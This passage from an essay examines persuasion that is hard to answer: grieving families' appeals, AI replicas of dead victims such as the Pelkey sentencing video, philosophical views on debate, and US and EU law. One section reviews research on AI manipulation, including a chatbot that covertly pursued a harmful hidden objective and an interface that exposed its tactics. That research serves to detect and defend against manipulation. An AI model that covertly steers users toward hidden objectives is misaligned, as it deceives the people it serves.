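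A voter who watches a victim's appeal and concludes that a weak bill will save many lives is like the police, while an opponent who knows the bill is weak is like the officer. It would help the voter to know who wrote the script and how much the bill is likely to achieve. The opponent already has that information but needs a way to use it without seeming to attack a dead child. The speaker could give her one by inviting questions or by keeping the details of the bill separate from the story.

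The voter's complaint is easier to state, because the campaign has led him to believe something false. The opponent's complaint is less obvious, since nobody has a right to disagree in public without disapproval. Voters are right to despise a lawmaker who jokes about murdered children, but a lawmaker has a fair complaint when a campaign sets out to make people despise her for answering at all. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether people would despise her as much for a civil, accurate objection as for a callous one, which is what the engineered campaign tries to achieve.

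Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself, and that wrongful manipulation always infringes some other right. On this view, the opponent would have to say which of her own rights the campaign had infringed. Plausibly, it infringed her right not to have people spread a false picture of her character. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago tricks Othello into believing that his wife Desdemona is unfaithful. Desdemona suffers the most from this lie, though Iago doesn't need to fool her. Similarly, a campaign that leads voters to see every objector as heartless can harm an objector without fooling her.

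### How AI researchers define manipulation

AI researchers have mostly adopted some version of the hidden-influence account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influencing people to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. It contrasts this with rational persuasion, which uses honest and rational arguments so that people authentically endorse what they come to believe. The report acknowledges that researchers disagree about where to draw the line between the two.

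A lawmaker who gives way to a grieving family fits neither description, because she is fully aware of what is happening and has not come to endorse anything. Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues write of changing people's beliefs or behaviour without their "full awareness or consent", and including consent could extend the definition to open pressure. But the studies they review generally measure changes in stated agreement, so those studies would also miss an opponent who fell silent but kept her opinion.

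In 2024 Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed examining the mechanisms of AI persuasion as well as its results. They distinguish AI that persuades with relevant facts and sound reasoning from AI that manipulates by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information. This is better here than examining results alone, because a message can work in an objectionable way even if it leads people to a good law. But an engineered campaign of true stories may misrepresent nothing about the victims, and an opponent who stays quiet may not be showing any bias if she has correctly worked out that speaking would lose her the next election.

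The taxonomy that Shen and colleagues built for their chatbot experiments comes closer. Besides hiddenness, it lists exploiting vulnerabilities, including through emotions and social norms, and tailoring messages to individuals. An influence does not need every feature to count as manipulation. Shen and colleagues also separate whether something is manipulation from whether it is wrong, which they say depends partly on how vulnerable the person is and whether the resulting action can be reversed. For example, the damage to an opponent's reputation when voters come to see her as heartless may be permanent, while lawmakers can repeal a bad law.

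The obvious remedy for hidden manipulation is to reveal it. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested this with 488 people who asked a chatbot for advice while it pursued a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that named the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs moved 78 percent less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people without the interface.

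An earlier trial with 12 people suggests that exposing a tactic mainly helps people who had not noticed it. The first version of the chatbot was so blatant that participants often recognised what it was doing, and the interface added little. The researchers then made the chatbot subtler for the main experiment. The lawmaker facing Joaquin Oliver's parents has already noticed the tactic, so exposing it would probably help little.

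These definitions are also designed mainly for an AI that manipulates its own user. In the five test requests, the user wants to influence someone else, who may never use the assistant. A monitor that searched the consultant's conversation for covert steering would find none, because the consultant has told the assistant what the messages are for.

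## Is public debate better or worse for speech that is hard to answer?

When a grieving family asks for a law, a lawmaker who keeps her objection to herself spares them some pain. But if her objection is sound, her silence harms everyone who will live under the law, including the family. Political philosophers disagree about whether public debate needs protection from speech that keeps people from objecting, or needs to make more room for it.

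### Reasons to hear the objection

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave the best-known account of a debate in which only reasons count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* traces the idea to his early work on eighteenth-century coffee houses and salons. There, at least in theory, people judged arguments by standards that applied to everyone and ignored the speaker's rank. A speaker's grief can influence how people judge an argument, as rank can, though grief is much more sympathetic.

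Habermas (1998) argues in *Communicative Ethics* that people who argue in earnest take four things for granted: nobody with something relevant to contribute is shut out, everyone has an equal chance to speak, speakers mean what they say, and no "external and internal coercion" affects whether people answer yes or no. The "unforced force of the better argument", as he calls it, can decide the matter only under these conditions.

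A hearing with a bereaved father in the front row can easily meet the first two conditions, since opponents can sign up to speak like anyone else. It may still fail the others. Opponents who praise a bill they dislike are not being sincere, and their fear of looking cruel is plausibly a form of internal coercion. A replica of a dead child raises another sincerity problem, because the child cannot mean the words, even if the parents who wrote them do.

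Habermas also holds that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept its consequences without coercion. By that standard, a unanimous vote by lawmakers who were afraid to object would count for very little. But no legislature has ever met the standard. Donors and party leaders pressure lawmakers every day, so a critic has to explain why a grieving family's pressure is worse. One answer is that lawmakers can complain openly about a party leader more easily than about a grieving family.

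John Stuart Mill's reasons in *On Liberty* (1859) are more practical. He wrote that social intolerance kills nobody and roots out no opinions, but "induces men to disguise them". The disguised opinion may be true, or may contain the part of the truth that the popular opinion lacks. Even if it is wrong, people who never have to answer it forget why their own view is right. Mill thought they should hear objections from people who believe them and will defend them as well as they can, so it would not be enough for a committee chair to remark that "some will ask about enforcement" and move on.

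Suppose five people at a hearing notice a drafting error in a gun-storage bill. If each has an even chance of mentioning it, whatever the others do, there is a 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97 percent, chance that somebody speaks up. If a grieving father's presence cuts each person's chance to one in ten, that figure falls to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. The error would then probably stay in the bill, even though the father wants a law that works.

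The bill's sponsors also become worse at judging what silence means. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all such bills contain an error and that nobody objects to a bill without one. If nobody objects at the hearing, the chance that the bill contains an error is only 3 percent when people speak fairly freely, but 37 percent when the father's presence makes them reluctant to object. A sponsor who has not noticed this reluctance will be far too confident that the bill is sound.

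The engineered campaign brands people who disagree as bad and immoral, which Mill called the "worst offence" in argument. He added that this tactic mostly helps opinions that already prevail, because people who attack a popular view can't safely insult its supporters. So the effect of a speech depends on where it is given. A father who asks for stricter gun laws in a town full of gun owners is a dissenter, but if he gives the same speech to a council that already agrees with him, he may help silence the last few doubters.

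John Stuart Mill would not have accepted every complaint from people faced with speech that is hard to answer. He warned against using offence as a test of fair discussion, because people take offence whenever an opponent argues forcefully and they struggle to reply. He also had little sympathy for people with secure incomes who merely feared being ill thought of. But he meant people who want no favours from the public, which excludes lawmakers because they want votes.

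### What calm argument leaves out

Iris Marion Young, an American political philosopher, thought that accounts of reasoned debate had overlooked internal exclusion, in which people are allowed to take part but their words get less weight because they do not speak in the expected way. Chambers (2007), in *Public Reason that Speaks to People*, explains how Young distinguished this from external exclusion, which keeps people out of the debate. A mother who cries while speaking at a public meeting may get the same three minutes as a lobbyist with slides but be taken less seriously because of how she speaks.

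Chambers finds three arguments in Young's defence of rhetoric. The first is that calm speech is not neutral, since people often use a detached tone to disguise their own interests. The second is that rules favouring calm speech tend to exclude groups with less power, whose members may speak in another style. The third is that a speaker who adapts her words to her listeners is paying attention to them, while a speaker who recites a neutral case may not be. Young objects that norms favouring calm speech "falsely identify objectivity with calm", in a passage quoted in Evergreen State College's *Deliberation as dispassionate and disembodied*.

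Testimony can also contain information. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, Young argues that people in different social positions know different things about how a society works, so hearing from them corrects biases and helps the public predict what a policy will do. A lawmaker who has never kept a gun in a house with children may not know where families put the key. This doesn't make any one speaker right, and Young points out that members of the same group usually disagree widely about policy.

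This is less of an attack on Habermas than it seems. Neblo (2020), in *Impassioned Democracy*, argues that for theorists like Habermas the opposite of reason is arbitrary power, not emotion. Habermas compared the role of feelings in moral reasoning to the role of sense perception in science. Scientists need observations but treat them as open to question.

Neblo's example is a citizens' panel in Oregon that studied mandatory minimum sentences for repeat drunk drivers. One participant gave a harrowing account of being hit by an impaired driver. The panellists then worked to turn this and other stories into reasons for and against the measure to present to voters, and moderators helped keep them from being overwhelmed. The participant did not have to sound calm, and the panel could still record reasons against the sentences. Few public debates have anyone whose job is to help people turn such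 stories into reasons on both sides.

Young's defence of rhetoric covers only modes of expression that "aim to co-operate" in solving shared problems. A furious parent can have that aim, but a consultant who wants to make the other side unable to answer does not. Young's idea of internal exclusion can also describe the consultant's opponent, who is in the room but can't say what she knows in a way the audience would accept. If that opponent is a lawmaker, she usually has a weaker claim to have been excluded than the parent does, since she has a staff, a vote and other chances to speak.

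### Emmett Till's casket

Anyone who wants to keep emotional force out of politics has to explain what Mamie Till-Mobley did wrong. In August 1955, white men in Mississippi kidnapped and murdered her son Emmett, a 14-year-old from Chicago. They beat and shot him, then used a large fan and barbed wire to sink his body in a river. His great-uncle identified him by his ring. According to the New-York Historical Society, the local authorities wanted to bury him immediately and agreed to send the body home only if the casket stayed sealed.

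Till-Mobley insisted on seeing her son's body, and then on an open casket. The undertaker asked her to reconsider and offered to retouch the body, according to OUPblog (2017). She refused, saying, "Let the world see what I've seen." Facing History and Ourselves' *Mamie Till-Mobley Chooses to Hold an Open-Casket Funeral* (2023) reports that more than 100,000 people came over four days. She also allowed *Jet* magazine and the *Chicago Defender* to circulate photographs. The Los Angeles Times' *Mamie Mobley, 81; Son's Killing Was a Civil Rights Symbol* reports that an estimated 20,000 people rallied in Harlem for a federal anti-lynching law.

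Campaigners had already spent decades making calm arguments against lynching. Till-Mobley presumably knew that lynchings happened, but Searchable Museum's *Who Was Emmett Till?* quotes her admission that when something happened to Black people in the South, she used to think it was their business and not hers. Habermas concedes that knowing what is right gives people only a weak motive to act on it, which is a serious problem for anyone who would rely on arguments alone.

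Emmett Till's funeral had much in common with the use of a simulated victim. A parent put a dead child in front of the public, without his consent, in a way that made indifference shameful. But the open casket displayed a fact, since anyone who looked could see what the killers had done. They had tried to hide the body, and officials had tried to keep it covered. Till-Mobley refused to have it retouched, which left the evidence as it was. Opponents could dispute that evidence with their own, and at the murder trial the defence tried, suggesting that the body was not Emmett's. His mother testified that it was. The jury acquitted two men, who later admitted the killing to a magazine.

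Suppose instead that the casket had stayed sealed and a campaign had commissioned a lifelike picture of the body from a witness's description. Visitors might have felt the same horror, but they could have learned nothing reliable from the picture that wasn't already in the description, and any mistake by the witness would have carried over into the picture. A synthetic Emmett who asked Congress for a particular bill would have expressed an opinion that the real Emmett may never have held. Till-Mobley spoke for herself and didn't attribute opinions to her son. The Miami Herald describes her as keeping the casket open for 47 years by speaking, writing and campaigning.

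The Shotline's voices also describe real deaths, and a call about Uzi Garcia may get the attention of someone who had stopped noticing them. But the synthetic voice is not evidence that those deaths happened, whereas a body or an original recording would be.

Emmett Till's body proved that men had tortured and killed a boy, but not how many others had died that way or whether a federal law would prevent more deaths. Supporters of the anti-lynching bill needed other evidence for that, and an opponent could argue about federal powers without disputing the photographs of his body. Congress did not make lynching a federal crime until 2022, whatever pressure the photographs put on it.

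### Authority about what?

In August 2005 Cindy Sheehan, whose son Casey had died in Iraq the year before, camped outside President George W. Bush's ranch in Texas and demanded a meeting. The New York Times columnist Maureen Dowd wrote that parents who had lost a child in the war had "absolute" moral authority. The New York Sun's *Absolute Authority?* pointed to the hundreds of other parents whose children had been killed in Iraq. One of them, Linda Ryan, objected that her son, a Marine, had totally believed in what he was doing.

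Dowd claimed that parents who lost children in Iraq have absolute authority. Nyhan answered in *The battle of grieving parents over Iraq* that they are "citizens just like the rest of us". He was commenting on a Wall Street Journal article by a bereaved parent who wrote that Sheehan, another bereaved parent, did not speak for him or her. The article's writer also rejected Dowd's claim, although it would have given the writer the same absolute authority.

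Ann Coulter objected to the same idea, complaining that her opponents put up spokespeople whom she could not answer. The publisher's description of her 2006 book *Godless*, which Biblio reproduces, calls this a "doctrine of infallibility" and cites Sheehan as an example. Liberty notes that even Tim Rutten, a Los Angeles Times columnist who compared the book to pornography, agreed that there was an argument in it.

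Coulter was partly right. Sheehan volunteered, so nobody had to pick her, but commentators did decide how long to treat her as an authority. According to a hostile piece in First of the Month, Democratic commentators began to question her judgement once she attacked Democrats such as Hillary Clinton, though her loss was the same as before.

Dowd does not say what the authority is about. Sheehan could speak with great authority about what it was like to lose Casey, and so about part of the harm the war did. But she also said that he had died for "lies" and for a neoconservative plan to benefit Israel, a statement that The New York Sun's *Sinister Piffle* sets beside Dowd's. Losing her son had taught her nothing about why the government went to war. Similarly, a mother whose son died in a school shooting understands the harm far better than any lawmaker does, but this does not tell her which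 law would have prevented it.

Some victims do acquire the second kind of authority. Ethan Song's parents spent years campaigning for a gun-storage bill and probably know more about it than most members of Congress do. They gained that knowledge through work, and a critic can test it by asking them about the bill.

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, examines a related habit among academics and activists, who often defer to whoever in the room belongs to a group that has suffered. He accepts that people can learn things from their position in society, but those who reach influential rooms tend to be the least typical members of their group. For example, a white journalist once offered Táíwò, a Black professor, her story about a kind of poor neighbourhood in which neither of them had grown up. Campaigns also select their spokespeople, who may be atypical of their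 group in the same way.

Táíwò also objects that pain is "a poor teacher" and can corrupt people as easily as it ennobles them. He adds that deference lets everyone else avoid responsibility and leaves traumatised people with a burden that others should share. For example, a senator who votes for a weak bill "for the family" leaves two bereaved parents to answer for whether it works.

His example of a better approach is Flint, Michigan, where residents noticed in 2014 that their tap water was discoloured and had an alarming smell. State officials insisted it was safe and issued a report that left out two contaminated samples. Táíwò writes that the residents needed the lead out of their water, not someone to understand how it felt to be poisoned. They distributed sampling kits and worked with scientists whose laboratories could identify the contamination and prove the report false.

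Speech that makes a harm hard to ignore improves public debate, but it makes debate worse when it also makes the proposed remedy hard to question. A speaker can often make a harm hard to ignore and still leave the remedy open to question, as Till-Mobley did.

### A contest of victims

Defenders of victims' campaigns can reply that opponents are free to find victims of their own. Sheehan's opponents did so, and Andrew Pollack argues against the gun laws that Manuel Oliver wants. If two bereaved parents contradict each other about a war, they can't both have absolute authority on it. Objecting also becomes easier, because a politician can side with one grieving family instead of contradicting the only one speaking publicly. Mill would probably have welcomed such contests. He thought fierce conflict between parts of the truth did less harm than "the quiet suppression of half of it", because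 calmer bystanders could learn from the conflict.

But bystanders learn only about victims who come forward. *Other ways to grieve* (2005), a blog post critical of Sheehan, says the overwhelming majority of bereaved military families grieved in private. It gives no count, but families who stay silent can't affect the contest, whatever they think. Victims no campaign wants, such as those with a criminal record, can't affect it either. The contest also gives both sides a reason to recruit grieving people, and Ronald Hayes's experience with the North Carolina attack ad shows how badly that can go.

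The timing of a law distorts the debate further. Suppose the storage law, which would save four of the 40 children killed each year with unlocked guns, also led to one death a year because someone couldn't reach a gun in time. It would save three lives a year on balance.

| People each year | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Children who die with unlocked guns | 40 | 36 |
| People who die because of the law | 0 | 1 |
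| Children whom the law saves | 0 | 4, but nobody knows which |

Suppose a law would prevent four of the 40 child deaths that a hazard causes each year, but would itself cause one death. Before the vote, all 40 bereaved families can ask for the law, and nobody has yet died because of it. After it passes, the family it harmed can point to a death that it caused, while the four families it helped have nothing to testify about because their children came home as usual. The other 36 might ask for a stricter law or conclude that this one does not work. Listeners could not work out from the testimony at either stage that the law saves three lives on balance, and hearing from more victims would not help. Objections about cost or drafting have no victims to present them.

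A campaign could invent one of the four children the law saves and label her as fictional. She would draw attention to real children whom nobody can identify, in a way no living witness could. But the figure of four would still have to come from someone who had studied the deaths.

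## How have courts and legislators drawn the line?

Long before AI could imitate anyone, American judges began arguing about testimony that is hard to answer decently. When a jury must choose between prison and death for a murderer, the victim's family usually wants to describe what it has lost. A defence lawyer who challenges the family may make the jury angrier with the client.

### How much grief may a jury hear?

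In *Booth v. Maryland* (1987), the US Supreme Court reviewed the death sentence of John Booth, who had murdered an elderly couple. At his sentencing, the prosecutor read the jury a victim impact statement, an account of the harm the crime did, which a state official had written after interviewing four of the couple's relatives. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment kept such statements out of capital sentencing.

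Justice Lewis Powell wrote in his opinion that a killer often knows nothing about the victim's family, so the family's grief is a poor measure of his guilt, and that nobody should live or die according to how articulate the victim's relatives are. He added that this kind of information is "not easily susceptible to rebuttal". A defendant can rarely show that a family has exaggerated its sleeplessness, and attacking a dead person's character in front of a jury is risky. Ann Coulter made much the same complaint about the 9/11 widows 19 years later.

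The Court overruled *Booth* four years later, in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991). Pervis Payne had killed a young mother and her two-year-old daughter and badly wounded her three-year-old son, Nicholas. At sentencing, Nicholas's grandmother testified that he cried for his mother and didn't understand why she never came home. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that defendants could offer almost any evidence about their own lives to win mercy, so the state should be able to show that the victim was an individual too. He rejected Powell's point about rebuttal, writing that a defence lawyer who thinks it unwise to challenge a family faces the same kind of tactical dilemma that lawyers face in other cases.

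*Payne* left defendants some protection. They can still challenge evidence as a violation of due process if it is so prejudicial that it makes the proceeding fundamentally unfair. The Court also left in place *Booth*'s rule that relatives in a capital case may not give opinions on the crime, the defendant or the right sentence, and in 2016 it told Oklahoma's courts that the rule still binds them. A grandmother can tell a capital jury how much a boy misses his mother, but not that the killer should die. The rule separates how bad a harm was from what should be done about it. Listeners should make the same distinction when a bereaved mother asks for a gun law. In non-capital cases, many states let relatives recommend a sentence.

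Judges tell jurors to ignore sympathy when they decide the facts, then let families appeal to it at sentencing. Mind Matters (2025) points out that this seems inconsistent, but jurors are answering a different question at each stage. A family's grief can show how much harm a shooting did, but not who fired the gun.

The Court has never settled how emotional the evidence shown to a jury may be. It passed up a chance to do so in *Kelly v. California* (2008), where prosecutors had shown the jury a 20-minute video about Sara Weir, the 19-year-old whom Douglas Kelly murdered. Her mother narrated the video over music by Enya. It ended with Sara's grave, followed by footage of people riding horses in Canada, which her mother described as the kind of heaven in which Sara belonged.

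The justices declined to hear the case, but John Paul Stevens, who had dissented in *Payne*, wrote a statement about it. He found the video moving but thought it gave jurors no information about Kelly's guilt and little about the family's loss, because most of the footage came from long before the murder. He argued that the Court, having allowed such evidence, had a duty to consider its limits. Stephen Breyer, who wanted to hear the case, objected particularly to the music and to scenes that didn't show Sara.

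Defenders of the video could answer that clips of Sara swimming and riding showed who she was, which *Payne* allows. The music is harder to defend on that ground, because the jury would have learned the same facts without it. A synthetic voice reading a family's script also adds no facts, and it can mislead listeners about whose words they are hearing.

### The Pelkey video

That was the main problem in *State v. Horcasitas*, the case about the AI video of Chris Pelkey that his sister Stacey Wales scripted. Bot Mutiny's *Arizona Appeals Court Vacates Sentence Because Judge Relied on AI Video* (2026) quotes the appeals court's opinion at length. A first jury found Gabriel Horcasitas guilty of shooting Pelkey, but a court threw out the verdicts because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury rejected Horcasitas's self-defence claim and convicted him of manslaughter.

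Ten people spoke for Pelkey at the sentencing on 1 May 2025, and the video came last, an NPR story on WBHM's website reports. It lasted nearly four minutes, according to Law360's *Deepfake Evidence Battles May Exacerbate Justice Inequities*. The AI figure began by saying he was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI". He told Horcasitas that he believed in forgiveness. The video also included real clips of Pelkey. It showed a real photograph he had once taken with an "old age" filter, which the AI figure used to joke about wrinkles, according to Court TV's *road rage victim delivers emotional impact statement through ai*.

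The figure also called the video a true representation of who Pelkey was, "not how the courtroom portrayed" him. This line was an argument rather than a memory, because a defendant who pleads self-defence has to portray the dead man as a threat, and Pelkey now seemed to be answering the defendant in person.

According to the opinion, Judge Todd Lang said from the bench, "I loved that AI." *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) quotes him as saying "I loved that video." He also said that he felt the video was genuine, and that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" reflected the character he had heard about that day. He added, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence."

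Lang then imposed the longest sentence available for the manslaughter, ten and a half years. Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* gives Arizona's range for manslaughter as seven to 21 years, but the prosecutors had alleged no aggravating factors, so Lang could not exceed the standard ten and a half. According to the opinion, the prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven, while Court TV reports that the prosecutors asked for nine and a half. Either way, Lang went beyond the prosecutors' request, as he said himself.

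Lang was more lenient in another way. Horcasitas had also pleaded guilty to endangerment and received more than two years for it. Prosecutors wanted him to serve the two sentences consecutively, for a total of over 11 years by the opinion's figure, but Lang let them run at the same time, so Horcasitas faced ten and a half years. It is therefore hard to tell whether the video made the punishment longer or shorter. Its message of forgiveness might encourage mercy, but showing a likeable victim might also make the killing seem worse.

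The defence did not object when the family played the video. Its lawyers may have felt that nobody could decently interrupt a dead man forgiving their client, or they may have hoped the forgiveness would help. But they did not stay silent. The docket of the Arizona Court of Appeals' *State v. Horcasitas* (2026) lists a notice of appeal dated the day of the sentencing. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Chris Pelkey's AI-generated victim impact statement draws criticism* also reported that Jason Lamm, one of Horcasitas's lawyers, called the video "inauthentic".

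### Why the appeals court vacated the sentence

Because the defence had not objected at the hearing, the Arizona appeals court could intervene only for "fundamental error", which is harder for a defendant to prove than ordinary error. On 30 September 2026, three judges found such an error. They upheld the conviction but vacated the manslaughter sentence and ordered a new sentencing.

The state and the family had a reasonable case for the video. According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), they argued that it was clearly the sister's work and no different from other videos that families show at sentencings. The state added that Wales had been close to her brother, that the script reflected what she believed he would have said, and that it agreed with something he had written, which another brother read in court.

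The judges compared the video with photographs in an earlier Arizona murder case, *State of Arizona v Edward James Rose* (2013). Rose had shot a police officer, and the photographs showed the officer's children at his grave. The state's Supreme Court upheld the death sentence, though Gault writes that it found the photographs close to the line. The appeals court held that the AI video "crossed that line". The children had stood at the grave, but Pelkey never said the words in the video. The judges described the thoughts attributed to him as "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister". They did not object to the real footage of him.

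This comparison depends on accuracy, not on how upsetting the material is. Photographs of children at their father's grave may well be more painful than a video of a smiling man talking about forgiveness, so a court that cared only about emotional force might have excluded the photographs and kept the video.

In the opinion's central phrase, the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believes Pelkey would have said and his own voice. If Wales had said, "I think my brother would have forgiven you," the judge could have considered how far to trust a claim about Pelkey from someone who loved him. When the video shows Pelkey himself saying "I believe in forgiveness", there seems to be no claim to question, because people are the best authorities on whether they forgive.

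The opening announcement about AI did not solve this. It explained how the family had made the picture and the voice, but the doubtful part was the opinion, and the video then claimed to represent Pelkey truly. The judges wrote that "no disclaimer could cure that error", which the lawyer Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, describes as attributing Wales's words to Pelkey.

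Lang's remarks support the appeals court. He was an experienced listener who had heard the label a few minutes earlier, yet he still spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness". Clark and Lewandowsky's participants did something similar when they relied on a confession they knew was fake. But Lang was talking to a bereaved family that had just shown him something very personal, so the warmth of his remarks may overstate the video's effect on his decision. The appeals court admitted that it couldn't tell precisely how the video affected the sentence, only that it "played a role".

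Wales told Gault that the judge "is unfairly represented with a soundbite", saying he spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once. Bot Mutiny notes that the opinion's excerpt refers to the video several times. Wales also pointed out that the family made the video after the guilty verdict and that no jury saw it. She did not deny wanting to influence the judge, and asked, "Isn't that what you want human connection to be?" In KYMA's *Arizona Court of Appeals orders resentencing in road-rage case over AI victim* (2026), she says her goal was to humanise her brother.

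She compared the ruling to courts' distrust of photographs in the nineteenth century, which took about 15 years and several landmark cases to overcome. Courts may well become more comfortable with AI reconstructions of events, which experts can check against physical evidence, but nobody can check a reconstruction of a dead man's opinion this way, however good the technology becomes.

Wales told Gault that she would give her own statement again at the new hearing and was prepared to read the script aloud herself. "Chris's sentiment does not change," she said. "The delivery method will." The ruling leaves room for this because her reading would restore the distance that the judges found missing. Gault reports that Lang will handle the resentencing, so he would hear the words from Wales after already seeing her brother appear to speak them.

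The opinion is the first in Arizona on an AI depiction of a victim at sentencing, and courts in other states need not follow it. It also leaves open the harder case of a family's video in which the AI figure says at the start and end, "My sister wrote this, and I never said it." That video would omit the sentence about a true representation, but the judges also thought the original unreliable because Wales had imagined its contents, and a more honest label would not change that.

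### Why the courtroom test does not transfer to politics

A lawmaker who receives a call from the Shotline could not rely on *Horcasitas*. Gabriel Horcasitas faced prison, and the Constitution guaranteed him a fair procedure before the state could send him there. A member of Congress has no right to a fair hearing before voters decide that she is heartless.

Courts also control what they hear. A judge can exclude a video and explain why, and an appeals court can order a new sentencing. A judge must base a decision on reliable information and legally relevant reasons, while citizens may vote for a candidate for any reason. A state that tried to screen political messages for reliability would have to decide which side's stories were reliable enough, and many people would reasonably rather tolerate a few misleading videos than give it that power.

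In the United States, the First Amendment would probably prevent the law from restricting this kind of persuasion. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court protected members of a Kansas church who had picketed near a Marine's funeral with signs celebrating the deaths of soldiers. The Marine's father had won millions of dollars for his distress, but the Court set the award aside because the signs addressed public issues. A grieving father's speech that embarrasses a senator does less harm than those signs did, so the First Amendment surely protects it too.

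The problem the appeals court identified also arises outside court, since a replica in a political advertisement attributes a family's opinion to the victim in the same way. Legislative committees are somewhat like courts because they choose their own witnesses. A committee could hear a mother in person, show real footage of her son and decline to hear a replica of him, without restricting what she may publish elsewhere.

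### Europe's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union has the law that sounds most likely to cover a socially unrebuttable message. Article 5 of its AI Act, in application since February 2025, prohibits certain manipulative uses of AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each of these conditions must hold:

- The AI system deploys subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
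- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose a campaign plays a labelled replica of a dead boy to a member of the European Parliament, who then drops her objection to a bill. The campaign has changed her behaviour, perhaps intentionally. But she knows who made the replica and what the bill would do, so her ability to make an informed decision seems intact when she chooses to keep quiet.

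The requirement of significant harm is a further obstacle. In its 2025 guidelines on the ban, the European Commission discusses physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. A swindler who clones a relative's voice to empty someone's bank account clearly causes such harm. A vote for a mediocre law usually does not, or at least nobody can show in time that it does. Damage to a reputation would have to be severe to qualify. The threshold is useful because without it regulators would be policing ordinary advertising and politics.

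The ban also concerns what an AI system does to people. If a parent delivers a speech that an assistant helped write, a regulator would struggle to argue that the assistant had deployed a technique on the audience. The same is true of the consultant's engineered campaign if real people tell the stories. Of the five test requests, the one with the passed-off victim comes closest to meeting the conditions, particularly if the group uses the story to take money from people who can't afford to lose it.

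Article 50 of the same Act requires anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter duties for evidently fictional or artistic work. A campaign that labels its replica therefore meets this requirement. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A replica of a real child plainly fits that definition. An invented refugee who resembles nobody in particular might not, although she may be more deceptive than the replica.

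EU rules on political advertising have applied since October 2025. They cover paid messages designed to influence a vote or a legislative process, so an advertisement supporting a gun law could fall under them even when no election is near. The publisher must mark it as political and make available who sponsored it, how much they paid and whether they targeted it at particular people. Voters can then look up who is behind a simulated victim, which a "made with AI" label doesn't show. The rules do not forbid the message. They also exclude personal opinions, so a mother who posts a replica of her son on her own account, without payment, would probably have no such duties.

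Google and Meta responded to these rules by ending political advertising on their services in the EU. This may hurt a small group of bereaved parents more than a large political party, because the group has fewer other ways to reach people.

### Election laws that protect candidates

By late 2025, 28 American states had passed laws on deepfakes in elections. Most apply for a limited period before a vote and either ban deceptive deepfakes or require labels on them. They typically protect candidates from videos that show them saying or doing things they never said or did.

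An October 2025 video from the National Republican Senatorial Committee shows what legislators were worried about. In it, an AI version of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, grins and repeats "every day gets better for us" during a government shutdown. Schumer had said those words to a reporter, but nobody had filmed him saying them, so the committee made up the delivery. The Pelkey video, by contrast, used words that Pelkey had never spoken.

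Most of these laws exclude a labelled replica of a shooting victim on more than one ground. The victim is not a candidate, the label removes the deception, and a campaign for a bill may not involve an election. Texas and Minnesota have broader laws that also cover fake depictions of people who aren't candidates, if the maker intends to influence an election. But a clear label would normally put the replica outside both laws, because Texas requires an intent to deceive and Minnesota requires a depiction so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it.

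These laws also have an odd gap for AI-generated victims who aren't labelled as such. Suppose a committee had wanted to accuse Roy Cooper of freeing a murderer and, rather than mislead a real father like Ronald Hayes, had used AI to generate a video of a weeping father. The video would harm Cooper as much as a fake video of him would, but a law limited to depictions of candidates would not help him because the video would depict somebody else.

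Free-speech challenges have weakened some of these laws. In 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, published a mock advertisement with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. He then sued California over a new law against deceptive election content. The law exempted parody only if it carried a label as large as the largest text in the video, and Kohls said such a label would fill his whole screen. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law that October, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025.

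Mendez reasoned that the state could rely on counter-speech, in which people answer a false or unfair video with speech of their own. This is the usual American remedy, and it works well against a fake video of a candidate, who can say, "That isn't me." It works less well against a message whose form makes answering it look cruel. That difficulty is a reason to help people answer, but courts would not accept it as grounds for banning a bereaved family's video.

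### Calls to mobile phones

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone services, ruled that AI voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. The Shotline opened six days after the ruling.

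The Shotline's calls could continue after the ruling because they went to office landlines. The 1991 law generally requires the recipient's consent for artificial or prerecorded voice calls to mobile phones, and it also places limits on such calls to homes. If a consultant sent the same recordings to voters' mobile phones without consent, each voter could sue for $500 a call, or up to three times that for a deliberate violation. A campaign that made 10,000 such calls would risk at least $5 million.

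A call that uses a labelled simulation of a victim can therefore be illegal when made to one telephone and legal when made to another. The law protects people from calls they didn't agree to receive, whatever the subject, so a call playing a recording of Manuel Oliver's real voice would need the same consent as one playing his son's synthetic voice.

### Who controls a dead person's likeness?

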